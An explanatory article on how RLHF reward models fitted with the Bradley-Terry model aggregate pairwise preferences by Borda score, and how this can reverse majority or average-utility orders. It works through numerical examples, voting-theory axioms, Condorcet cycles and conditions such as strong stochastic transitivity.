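# How aggregating pairwise preferences can reverse the order of responses, and how to test reward models for it

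## What a reversal is and how comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, like being helpful or writing a good summary. People who can't define a good answer can usually still say which of two answers is better, so developers collect many of these comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses that score well.

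A reversal is a pair of responses in which the one that most people prefer, and that is also better for people on average, ends up with the lower score after the comparisons are aggregated. In some set-ups, this happens even when every person prefers that response. Reversals can occur even with careful annotators and a large dataset.

### From two responses to a label

A language model writes two responses to a prompt, which is either a single request or the whole conversation so far. An annotator reads both and chooses the better one, and the recorded choice is called a label. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, the annotators are people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

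Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie, but still reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training the reward model, as other projects do. So even when developers collect the strength of a preference, they usually don't use it to train the reward model. Lambert also points out that both responses may be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the other.

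The win rate of one response over another is the share of annotators, or of labels, that prefer it. If 60 people in 100 prefer a to b, the win rate of a over b is 60%. Win rates mostly can't be looked up in the training data, because each response typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models. There, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model's training set is closer to a collection of single votes on different pairs, so the network has to infer the other preferences from what the responses have in common.

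### From labels to a score

Nearly everyone fits the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It ties the chance that one response beats another to the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

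To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads its final internal state and outputs one number. They then adjust the network to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

If the model already scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss on that label is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31. Training on each label therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the model currently scores the rejected response higher.

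Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a single pair. The loss is smallest at a reward gap of about 0.41, where the formula gives 60%. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces the win rate.

With more than two responses, one set of scores has to match several win rates, and the gaps between scores add up. If a beats b 60% of the time, the gap between them is 0.41. If b beats c 90% of the time, that gap is 2.20. The gap between a and c then has to be about 2.60, which means a should beat c 93% of the time. Real people may not vote that way, and the procedure doesn't check whether they do. When they don't, no set of scores matches all the win rates, so the fit gives the scores that come closest.

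Developers use the finished scores in two main ways. They can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, either to show to a user or to train on. They can also use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Sun and colleagues argue that the reward model only has to get the order right for these purposes, because changing the scores without changing their order still identifies the better response. That is true for picking the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but it still moves probability towards the wrong response if the order is wrong.

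### What the fit does with disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a set of assumptions about annotators, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Every response has one fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the same one for every pair. Under these assumptions, the 40 people in 100 who chose b over a were judging the same true values as everyone else, but their biases happened to outweigh the gap between a and b. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the method as treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

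*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes some versions that let annotators differ by estimating each one's reliability and multiplying the score gap by it, so that erratic annotators count for less. These versions still use the same underlying scores for everyone, so an annotator with consistent but unusual tastes mostly just looks unreliable.

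Some disagreement between annotators is certainly noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if combining labels cancels out careless mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two datasets with several annotators per pair, setting aside pairs on which people had only slight preferences or called a tie. Annotators still disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to taste or vague prompts. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the cases respectively, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. The samples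 were small and the researchers agreed only moderately well on how to classify them, but it would take a large mistake to overturn the overall result.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not reflect any of this. The models gave similar score gaps on pairs that divided people and pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every individual label and not just the majority's.

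It is hard to tell from vote counts whether annotators disagree by mistake or because their tastes differ. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha cites this result against the habit of treating annotators as noisy instruments that all measure one quantity. But leaving ties aside, four people who each independently picked the better response 82% of the time would produce about the same rate by chance. Showing that people differ in taste requires more annotators per pair, or annotators whose choices can be tracked across many pairs.

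### A reversal needs a reference order

A reversal is a pair of responses that the learned scores put in the opposite order to the reference order, which is the order the tester has decided the reward model should reproduce. One tester may choose the order of average benefit and another the order that majorities would vote for, so the same scores can contain a reversal under one reference order and none under the other. Disagreement among annotators is therefore not a reversal in itself, and neither is a low score for somebody's favourite response.

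*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a small constructed case in which this choice makes no difference. A prompt has three possible responses, and each person gets some value, or utility, from each.

| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
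| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | |

The average utility of a response is the mean of how good it is to each annotator, so it accounts for strength of preference. It is 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. In direct votes, a beats both b and c with 60% of the votes, and b beats c with 90%. A tester would therefore rank the responses a, b, c by either average utility or majority vote.

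The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless ranks b first. Suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often, every label goes into the fit, and each response can take any score, with no neural network linking the scores (a free-score fit). With the score of c set to 0, a scores about 1.03 and b about 1.17. These scores imply that 46% of people prefer a to b, when 60% do. b scores higher because of its record against c. Anyone who uses the scores to pick the best of the three will choose b, which most people like less than a and which is worth less than half as much as a on average.

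Each person in the table labels without error, always picking the response that is worth more to him or her. But the labels depend on which group the person belongs to, and the reward model is fitted without that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input.

### Why more labels do not help

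A reward model can also get a pair wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as having too few labels. If five random people compare a with b, there is about a 32% chance that most of them will prefer b. With 101 people, the chance is about 2%.

Another reason is labelling error, where an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. If a third of all labels flip at random, the 60% win rate of a over b shrinks to about 53%. a is still ahead, but it takes more labels to detect the smaller margin. An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this: noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted, though a little less tightly. The proposed explanation is that the noise averages out given enough samples. However, the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so the labels departed from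 the truth in exactly the way the fit assumes, which makes this about the most favorable test possible.

Neither remedy fixes the reversal in the three-response example. The win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% are already the true ones for the whole population, and the fit to them puts b first. A small sample might put a first by luck, but with enough labels of the same kind, the fit will put b first.

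When the reference order is average utility, no method can always recover it from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this using only two responses. Suppose the first is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better on average. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. In both populations, votes between the two responses split 50-50. Any method that uses only the votes must therefore give both populations the same scores, so it will fail to give the right order for at least one of them.

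## Choosing the order to test against

Before looking for reversals, a tester has to choose the reference order. The main candidates are average utility, the majority order, the Borda score, unanimity, and the order of one named group or panel of experts. They can disagree completely, even with seven annotators and three responses.

Suppose a prompt asks about a common painkiller. Response x is short and y is more detailed. Response z rambles, but it warns about a drug interaction that matters only to the seventh annotator. Each annotator gets a value between 0 and 10 from each response and always prefers the one with the higher value.

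| Number of annotators | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | y, z, x |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | z, y, x |

The Borda score of a response is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from those that annotators compare it with. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the score is the mean of the response's two win rates.

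| Response | Average utility | Direct votes | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (4×3 + 2×1 + 0) / 7 = 2.0 | beats y 4–3, beats z 4–3 | (4/7 + 4/7) / 2 = 57% |
| y | (4×2 + 2×3 + 1) / 7 = 2.1 | loses to x 3–4, beats z 6–1 | (3/7 + 6/7) / 2 = 64% |
| z | (4×1 + 2×2 + 10) / 7 = 2.6 | loses to x 3–4, loses to y 1–6 | (3/7 + 1/7) / 2 = 29% |

Average utility ranks the responses z, y, x. The majority order is the reverse, x, y, z, and the Borda order is y, x, z.

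A free-score fit to these votes follows the Borda order, so a tester who chose Borda as the reference would find no reversals. With the majority order as the reference, the tester would find one, because y scores above x. With average utility, the tester would find two, because z scores below both x and y.

### Average utility

To rank responses by average utility, the tester needs a number from each annotator for each response, such as a rating or a measurement of how much the response helped. Choices between two responses don't generally supply these numbers.

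If the developer wants to do as much good as possible for the people who use the model, average utility measures that directly. In the example, the drug warning is worth a lot to one person, and the average reflects how much, whereas in a vote that person counts for one seventh of the total however much is at stake.

Averaging the values assumes that the numbers mean the same thing for different people. If the tester rescales each annotator's values so that that annotator's worst response is worth 0 and best is worth 1, the averages become 0.57 for x, 0.59 for y and 0.29 for z, and z drops from first place to last. The rescaling changes the units but not any annotator's preferences, and the ratings don't show which units are right.

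A few extreme ratings can also decide the order. If the seventh annotator had given z a 6 instead of a 10, y would have the highest average. This sensitivity is useful if the 10 reflects a real danger, but not if the annotator tends to give high ratings.

The average also doesn't reflect how the benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. Both have an average utility of 2, so they tie. A tester who cares about the worse-off half could multiply the two halves' values instead of averaging them, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

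### The majority order

In the majority order, each response beats every later one in a direct vote. To find this order, a tester needs enough votes on each pair to tell which response the majority prefers, but doesn't need ratings. Close pairs need many votes. If 55% of a population prefers one response, a tester needs about 270 randomly chosen annotators for a 95% chance of identifying the majority's choice.

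Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues for this kind of standard. When people legitimately disagree about how an AI system should behave because they have different values, Micha suggests judging an aggregation method by axioms, meaning rules that any acceptable method should obey. One axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires the method to return the order that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such an order exists and a reward function can produce it.

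Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, list two related axioms that only concern first place:

- **Majority consistency:** if more than half of the annotators rank a response first, it must come first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** if a response beats every other one in direct votes, it must come first. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner.

In the example, four of the seven annotators rank x first, so x beats both other responses. The Borda order puts y first, which violates all three axioms.

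Majority voting ignores strength of preference, which is the opposite of average utility's weakness. Replacing x with z would lower the utility of each of the four annotators in the largest group by 2 points and raise the seventh annotator's by 10, but x still wins the vote by 4 to 3.

### The Borda score

To compute Borda scores, a tester needs the win rate of every pair and the comparison distribution, which is how often each response or pair is shown to annotators. When every annotator ranks all the responses, the tester can use an older counting method, also given in Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences. With three responses, an annotator's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. In the example, y gets 9 points in total, x gets 8 and z gets 4.

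y wins because it is broadly acceptable. Nobody ranks it last, while three annotators rank x last and four rank z last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, although the count contains only ranks, so it can miss a strong objection from someone who ranks the response second.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives some reason to care about broad acceptability. It covers 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three annotators accepted more than one response. Counting only the top response for each prompt produced the ranking A, B, C, while counting every response with majority support produced B, A, C. Two out of three is a low bar for a majority, but the result suggests that many prompts have several good answers and that counting only the winners loses this information.

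The standard complaint about Borda is that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could partly explain why language models sometimes feel like "the safe average", even apart from deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from the mathematics, which the paper did not test by measurement.

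The Borda order of two responses also depends on which other responses annotators compare them with. If the tester removes z from the example, x has a Borda score of 57% and y has 43%, so x moves ahead of y without any annotator changing preferences.

### Is it a defect to follow Borda?

Xiao and colleagues think a good aggregation method should satisfy at least one of the three majority axioms, but the Borda count satisfies none. It only guarantees that a response everyone prefers to another will rank above it, as nearly every standard voting method does. On their view, a reward model that follows Borda ranks some pairs incorrectly.

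The defence starts from Arrow's theorem, which covers methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective order. No such method can produce an order for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means that the collective order of two responses depends only on how each person orders those two. Majority voting satisfies independence but doesn't always produce an order, while Borda always produces an order, possibly with ties, but violates independence.

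Stanford's chapter notes that Borda does satisfy a weaker form of independence, in which the choice between two responses may depend on how many others each person ranks between them, as well as on which of the two they prefer. This arguably improves on a bare vote, since someone who places five responses between y and z probably has a stronger preference than someone who ranks them next to each other. The number of responses in between is only a rough guide to strength of preference, though, because five near-copies of one response count as much as five distinct responses.

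So a developer who wants broadly acceptable responses, and who has chosen the comparison set with care, can reasonably use Borda as the target. The departure from majority opinion is then intended. It is harder to defend when nobody made that choice and the order came from whichever responses happened to be in the dataset. Using Borda as the reference order also has a practical drawback. The free-score fit already follows Borda, so the test can find the neural network's mistakes but can't show whether the aggregation was a good idea.

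Xiao and colleagues offer another reason why breaking the majority axioms may matter less than it seems. They prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, the fit reproduces the majority order in those labels whenever one exists, and it puts any Condorcet winner first. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair.

But each "majority" in this theorem is a single person's choice. Take the earlier example in which a beats b with 60% of the vote, a beats c with 60%, and b beats c with 90%. If a different random annotator labels each pair, the chance that all three labels match the population's majorities is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 32%. So the theorem shows that the fitted scores agree with the labels, but not that they match what most people in the population would choose.

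### Unanimity

Unanimity requires only that y rank above z if every annotator prefers y to z. This is a much weaker requirement, and the hardest of the five to argue against. Average utility, the majority order and the Borda order all satisfy it when each annotator has a consistent ranking, so a tester can use it without first choosing among them. A reward model whose scores share parameters can still violate unanimity.

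However, requiring unanimity leaves most pairs undecided. It decides none in the painkiller example, where the most lopsided vote is 6 to 1. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of five professional designers to compare AI-generated designs such as posters and logos. All five designers in a group agreed on only 17.3% of pairs, and they split 3–2 on 46.6%.

Small panels can also be unanimous by chance. If 80% of a population prefers y, five random annotators will all choose it about a third of the time. A tester therefore needs several annotators on each pair and should claim unanimity only within the panel. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous and the check is of little use.

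### A named group or an expert standard

A tester can also decide to count only some people's judgements. These might be the judgements of a panel of doctors for a medical prompt, or of people who live in a particular country for a product sold there. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers similarly used their own labels as the standard for checking the hired annotators.

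The dataset has to record who gave each label, and enough members of the group have to judge each pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset labeled by 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators were told to rank responses only by their own preferences and values. A tester could use this kind of data to test whether a reward model reproduces the order that Brazilian annotators prefer, if enough of them had compared the same responses.

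Experts are the natural choice when a response can be factually wrong in ways that other annotators would miss. Relying on them is harder to justify on questions of taste or values, where the tester is deciding whose views to leave out. The tester also still needs one of the other orders. If ten doctors disagree, the tester has to average their ratings, count their votes or combine their rankings in some other way.

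### When majorities form a cycle

The majority order doesn't always exist. Suppose three annotators rank three responses like this:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b, annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each response beats one of the others by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by the same margin. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

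Any ranking of these three responses contradicts at least one majority. For example, the order a, b, c contradicts the majority that prefers c to a. The same is true of a reward model's scores, because they always produce a ranking unless some are tied. When the reference is the majority order, the tester should report the cycle and not count any of the three pairs as a reversal.

The other reference orders are less affected. All three responses have a Borda score of 50%, so they tie. A tester who has ratings can still rank them by average utility.

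In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no vote is tied, a set of scores can match every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses. A tester can therefore tell whether a set of responses has a cycle by checking every group of three, which is 4 groups for four responses and 120 for ten.

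Majority votes can still identify a best response when other responses form a cycle. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A reward model that doesn't rank the fourth response first is wrong by the majority standard.

When there is no single winner, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. The tester can then count a reversal whenever an outside response scores higher than a member.

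### How often cycles happen

Liu and colleagues simulated annotators ranking three responses, varying the share who held each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. They also prove that, for any fixed number of annotators (three or more), the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The proof covers annotators who rank the responses completely at random, as well as a model in which each response has a weight, within fixed limits, and annotators tend to rank heavier responses higher.

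A cycle somewhere among hundreds of responses can occur even when most pairs have clear majorities, so the result is less serious for reward models than it sounds. In the weighted model, a random annotator is always more likely to prefer the heavier of two responses. If the weights differ and enough people vote, the majority will prefer the heavier response in every pair, and there will be no cycles. Cycles appear in the theorem because the panel stays small while the number of responses grows, and many of those responses are nearly tied.

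The same thing can happen in real data when each pair has few labels. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, the population's preferences have no cycle. If a different random annotator labels each pair, the three labels still form a cycle 24% of the time.

Measured cycle rates therefore need a baseline. Zhu and colleagues had five designers rank four images per prompt, on 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. The majority votes contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five people ranking the images at random would have produced a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. Five-person samples from other datasets also had rates below this baseline: 6.0% for a set of AI-generated images, 10.7% for sushi and 14.6% for films.

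Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with noise added, and that the low rates rule out factions with opposing tastes. But the low rates don't rule out such factions. Two factions with exactly opposite rankings never produce a cycle in a panel of five, because the larger faction wins every vote. In the painkiller example, three groups with different tastes also produce no cycle.

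Evidence on text is less direct, because it mostly concerns whole language models rather than individual responses. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the pooled votes from LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena). These votes cover many prompts, so they can't show how often the answers to a single prompt form a cycle.

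Pooling can also hide a cycle within one group of users. Khalaf and colleagues give a constructed example with English and Spanish speakers. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Each comparison splits 80 to 20 within each group. If more than half of the votes come from English speakers, the pooled votes rank the models 1, 2, 3. A tester who has chosen Spanish speakers as the reference group would need to look at their votes separately to see the cycle.

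Labels from a language model can also contain cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's judgements of responses from the Nectar dataset. These cycles come from inconsistent judgements by a single model, so they aren't evidence of disagreement between people.

A tester who finds a cycle should check whether it persists with more data. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks eight language models by their results in strategic games. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average, but the full set of results contained none. For preference data, the equivalent check is to resample the annotators many times and count how often the same cycle appears. If it often disappears, the tester should collect more votes before reporting either a cycle or a reversal.

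## How comparisons with a third response reverse a pair

In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, most people prefer a to b and there is no cycle, but the free-score fit still ranks b above a. This happens because the fit orders responses by their Borda scores, and b gets much of its score from beating c 90% of the time.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Suppose a developer builds each comparison by drawing two responses independently, and each draw gives response z with probability w_z, its weight. Let p_yz be the win rate of y over z, r_y the score of y, and σ the logistic function. With unlimited labels, the developer knows every win rate exactly and only has to find the scores that minimize the loss.

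When r_y rises slightly, the loss on labels where y beat z changes at a rate of σ(r_y − r_z) − 1, which is negative, so the loss falls. On labels where y lost to z, the rate is σ(r_y − r_z), which is positive, so the loss rises. Since y wins a share p_yz of these labels, the average rate is σ(r_y − r_z) − p_yz, which is the fitted win rate minus the observed one.

At the minimum, this difference must average zero over all of y's opponents, because otherwise a small change in r_y would reduce the loss further. So for every response y:

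Σ w_z σ(r_y − r_z) = Σ w_z p_yz

Both sums run over every response z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the overall win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. The fit therefore matches each response's overall win rate, but it can still order individual pairs incorrectly.

Let f(t) = Σ w_z σ(t − r_z), the predicted overall win rate of a response with score t. Every term in the sum increases with t, so f does too. By the equation above, f(r_y) equals the Borda score of y, and f is the same function for every response. Therefore, a has a higher fitted score than b exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

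Halpern and colleagues give this proof for any set of weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the equal-weight case with a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the score of a response that wins all its comparisons would grow without limit.

A random draw sometimes picks y itself, which counts as a tie in the proof. With equal weights, these ties move every Borda score towards 50% without changing the order. In the example, a's average win rate over the two other responses is 60%, b's is 65% and c's is 25%. With the ties, the Borda scores are 57%, 60% and 33%.

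The last step of the proof holds only if every response faces the same mix of opponents. If annotators compare a mostly with strong responses and b mostly with weak ones, f differs between a and b, and their overall win rates no longer determine which has the higher score.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation setting predicted wins equal to observed wins first appeared in a 1929 paper by Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Ford in 1957. Daniels restated it in 1969 and Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that win rates followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

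Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem on an artificial problem where the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Average utility therefore rises across the whole range. The Borda score rises to about 0.90 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and then rises to only 0.55 at 1. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores and differed from average utility. A direct vote between 0.79 and 1 is a tie, so the large gap between their Borda scores comes entirely from comparisons with other options.

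Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It implicitly scores each response by how much more likely training makes it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unlimited data these implicit scores also follow the Borda order.

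### How c changes the order of a and b

For the three-response example, the Borda scores and fitted scores are:

| Response | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33 | 0 |

The fitted scores imply that a beats b 46% of the time and c 74% of the time. In the real votes, a beats each of them 60% of the time. The fit underestimates a against b by 14 percentage points and overestimates it against c by the same amount, so a's average win rate is still 60%.

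The labels give conflicting evidence about the gap between a and b. The direct vote of 60% for a implies that a should score 0.41 above b. The votes against c imply that a should score 1.79 below b, because a needs to score 0.41 above c to beat it 60% of the time, while b needs to score 2.20 above c to beat it 90% of the time. The fit is a compromise that puts a about 0.15 below b.

If the developer deletes c and every comparison that includes it, only the direct vote between a and b remains. The fit then puts a's score 0.41 above b's, which reproduces a's 60% win rate.

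Letting c affect the order can be reasonable, because c's place in someone's ranking can roughly indicate how strongly that person prefers a to b, or b to a. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Arrow's independence condition is too strict for this reason.

In this example the guide is misleading. Out of every 100 people, 60 rank the responses a, b, c, and each gives a one point more than b. Another 30 rank them b, c, a, and each gives b two points more than a. The other 10 rank them c, b, a, and each gives b one point more than a. In total, b gains 70 points over a from the last two groups and a gains 60 over b from the first, so b comes out ahead. But in the underlying values, the 60 prefer a by 7, while the 30 prefer b by 3 and the 10 prefer b by 1. In the count, the 30 appear to have the strongest preference only because they rank c between b and a.

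### A criterion for any pair

The same calculation works for any two responses. Writing out both Borda scores and subtracting gives:

Borda(a) − Borda(b) = (w_a + w_b)(p_ab − ½) + Σ w_c (p_ac − p_bc)

The direct term, (w_a + w_b)(p_ab − ½), is positive when most people prefer a to b. The third-response term, Σ w_c (p_ac − p_bc), compares how well a and b do against every other response c. The fit reverses a majority for a if and only if the third-response term is negative and larger in magnitude than the direct term.

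In the example, each weight is 1/3. The direct term is 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.067, and the third-response term is 1/3 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.1. The total is −0.033, so b ranks first.

With three equally weighted responses, a reversal requires b's win rate over c to exceed a's by more than 2p_ab − 1. If each annotator has a consistent ranking, only those who rank the responses b, c, a add to this lead. They all belong to the minority who prefer b to a, so the lead cannot exceed that minority's share of annotators.

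| Share preferring a to b | Lead b needs against c | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | over 10 points | 45 points |
| 60% | over 20 points | 40 points |
| 65% | over 30 points | 35 points |
| 70% | over 40 points | 30 points |

So a third response can reverse a majority only if that majority is smaller than two thirds, which means it can reverse 65% but not 70%. With m equally weighted responses, the cut-off is (m − 1)/m, because each person in the majority ranks a at least one place above b, while each person in the minority can rank b at most m − 1 places above a. With ten responses, the other eight can in principle reverse a majority of almost 90%.

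Small differences also add up as the number of responses grows. If 60% of people prefer a to b, and annotators also compare both with eight other responses, b needs an average win rate against those eight only slightly more than 2.5 percentage points higher than a's to rank above a. A tester looking at the comparisons with any one of those eight would probably not notice the difference.

Voting theorists studied this sort of instability long before RLHF. *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* traces it to Fishburn, who showed in 1981 that under a scoring rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, the order of the remaining candidates can reverse no matter which candidate drops out. In 1988, Saari generalized the result to all subsets of candidates for most scoring rules, with Borda among the few exceptions.

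Borda is safer than other scoring rules because a candidate's average win rate over all its opponents is also the average of its results with each opponent left out in turn. The Borda winner therefore can't fall to last place whichever candidate drops out. But the removal of one particular candidate can still reverse the whole order of the others, as these seven voters show:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
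|---|---|
| 3 | c, b, a, d |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 2 | a, d, c, b |

With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, a gets 13 points, b gets 12, c gets 11 and d gets 6. If d drops out and first place is worth 2 points and second 1, c gets 8, b gets 7 and a gets 6. All seven voters prefer a to d, but adding d moves a from last of the three to first. The majorities among a, b and c form a cycle, so a tester using the majority order wouldn't count either result as a reversal of those pairs. Still, it would be hard to defend a ranking that depends on whether d was in the dataset.

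### Conditions that rule out a reversal

The simplest case in which no majority is reversed is when the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit then reproduces the win rate of every pair that annotators compare, so a response scores higher than another whenever most people prefer it. Otherwise, the fit minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities) between the observed win rates and its own, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it.

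Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of annotators generally doesn't follow the formula, even when each annotator does. Suppose that for half the annotators, a scores 2 points above b, and b and c score the same. For the other half, a and b score the same, and b scores 2 points above c. Pooled, they prefer a to b 69% of the time and b to c 69% of the time. A single set of scores that matched both rates would predict that a beats c 83% of the time, but the true rate is 88%, because a scores 2 points above c for every annotator. The pooled preferences therefore don't follow the formula, although they still rank a above b and b above c.

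#### Strong stochastic transitivity

A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, also prevents comparisons with other responses from reversing any majority preference. It requires that whenever a beats or ties b and b beats or ties c, a's win rate over c is at least as high as both a's win rate over b and b's win rate over c. If p_ab is 60% and p_bc is 90%, then p_ac must be at least 90%, but in the three-response example it is only 60%.

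Under this condition, if most people prefer a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other response c. When b beats c, this follows from the definition. When c beats a, applying the definition to c, a and b shows that c beats b by at least as much as it beats a. In the remaining case, a beats or ties with c, while b loses to c. The third-response term in the criterion is therefore never negative, whatever the weights.

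Data that follow the Bradley-Terry formula always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but data can satisfy it without following the formula. For example, win rates of 60% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 90% for a over c satisfy it, but scores that matched the first two rates would predict 69% for the third. Fitting the formula to these data still ranks the responses in the order a, b, c.

Milder versions of transitivity don't prevent the reversal. The three-response example has no majority cycle, and a's 60% win rate over c is at least as high as the smaller of the other two win rates, but the fit still reverses a and b.

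#### Variation that is the same for every response

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a different condition for when the reference order is average utility. They split each person's utility for a response into the response's average utility and that person's deviation from it. If the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, the fit preserves the average-utility order. The theorem also requires that the difference between two deviations have a nonzero probability of falling close to zero on either side, which is true for normal and uniform distributions.

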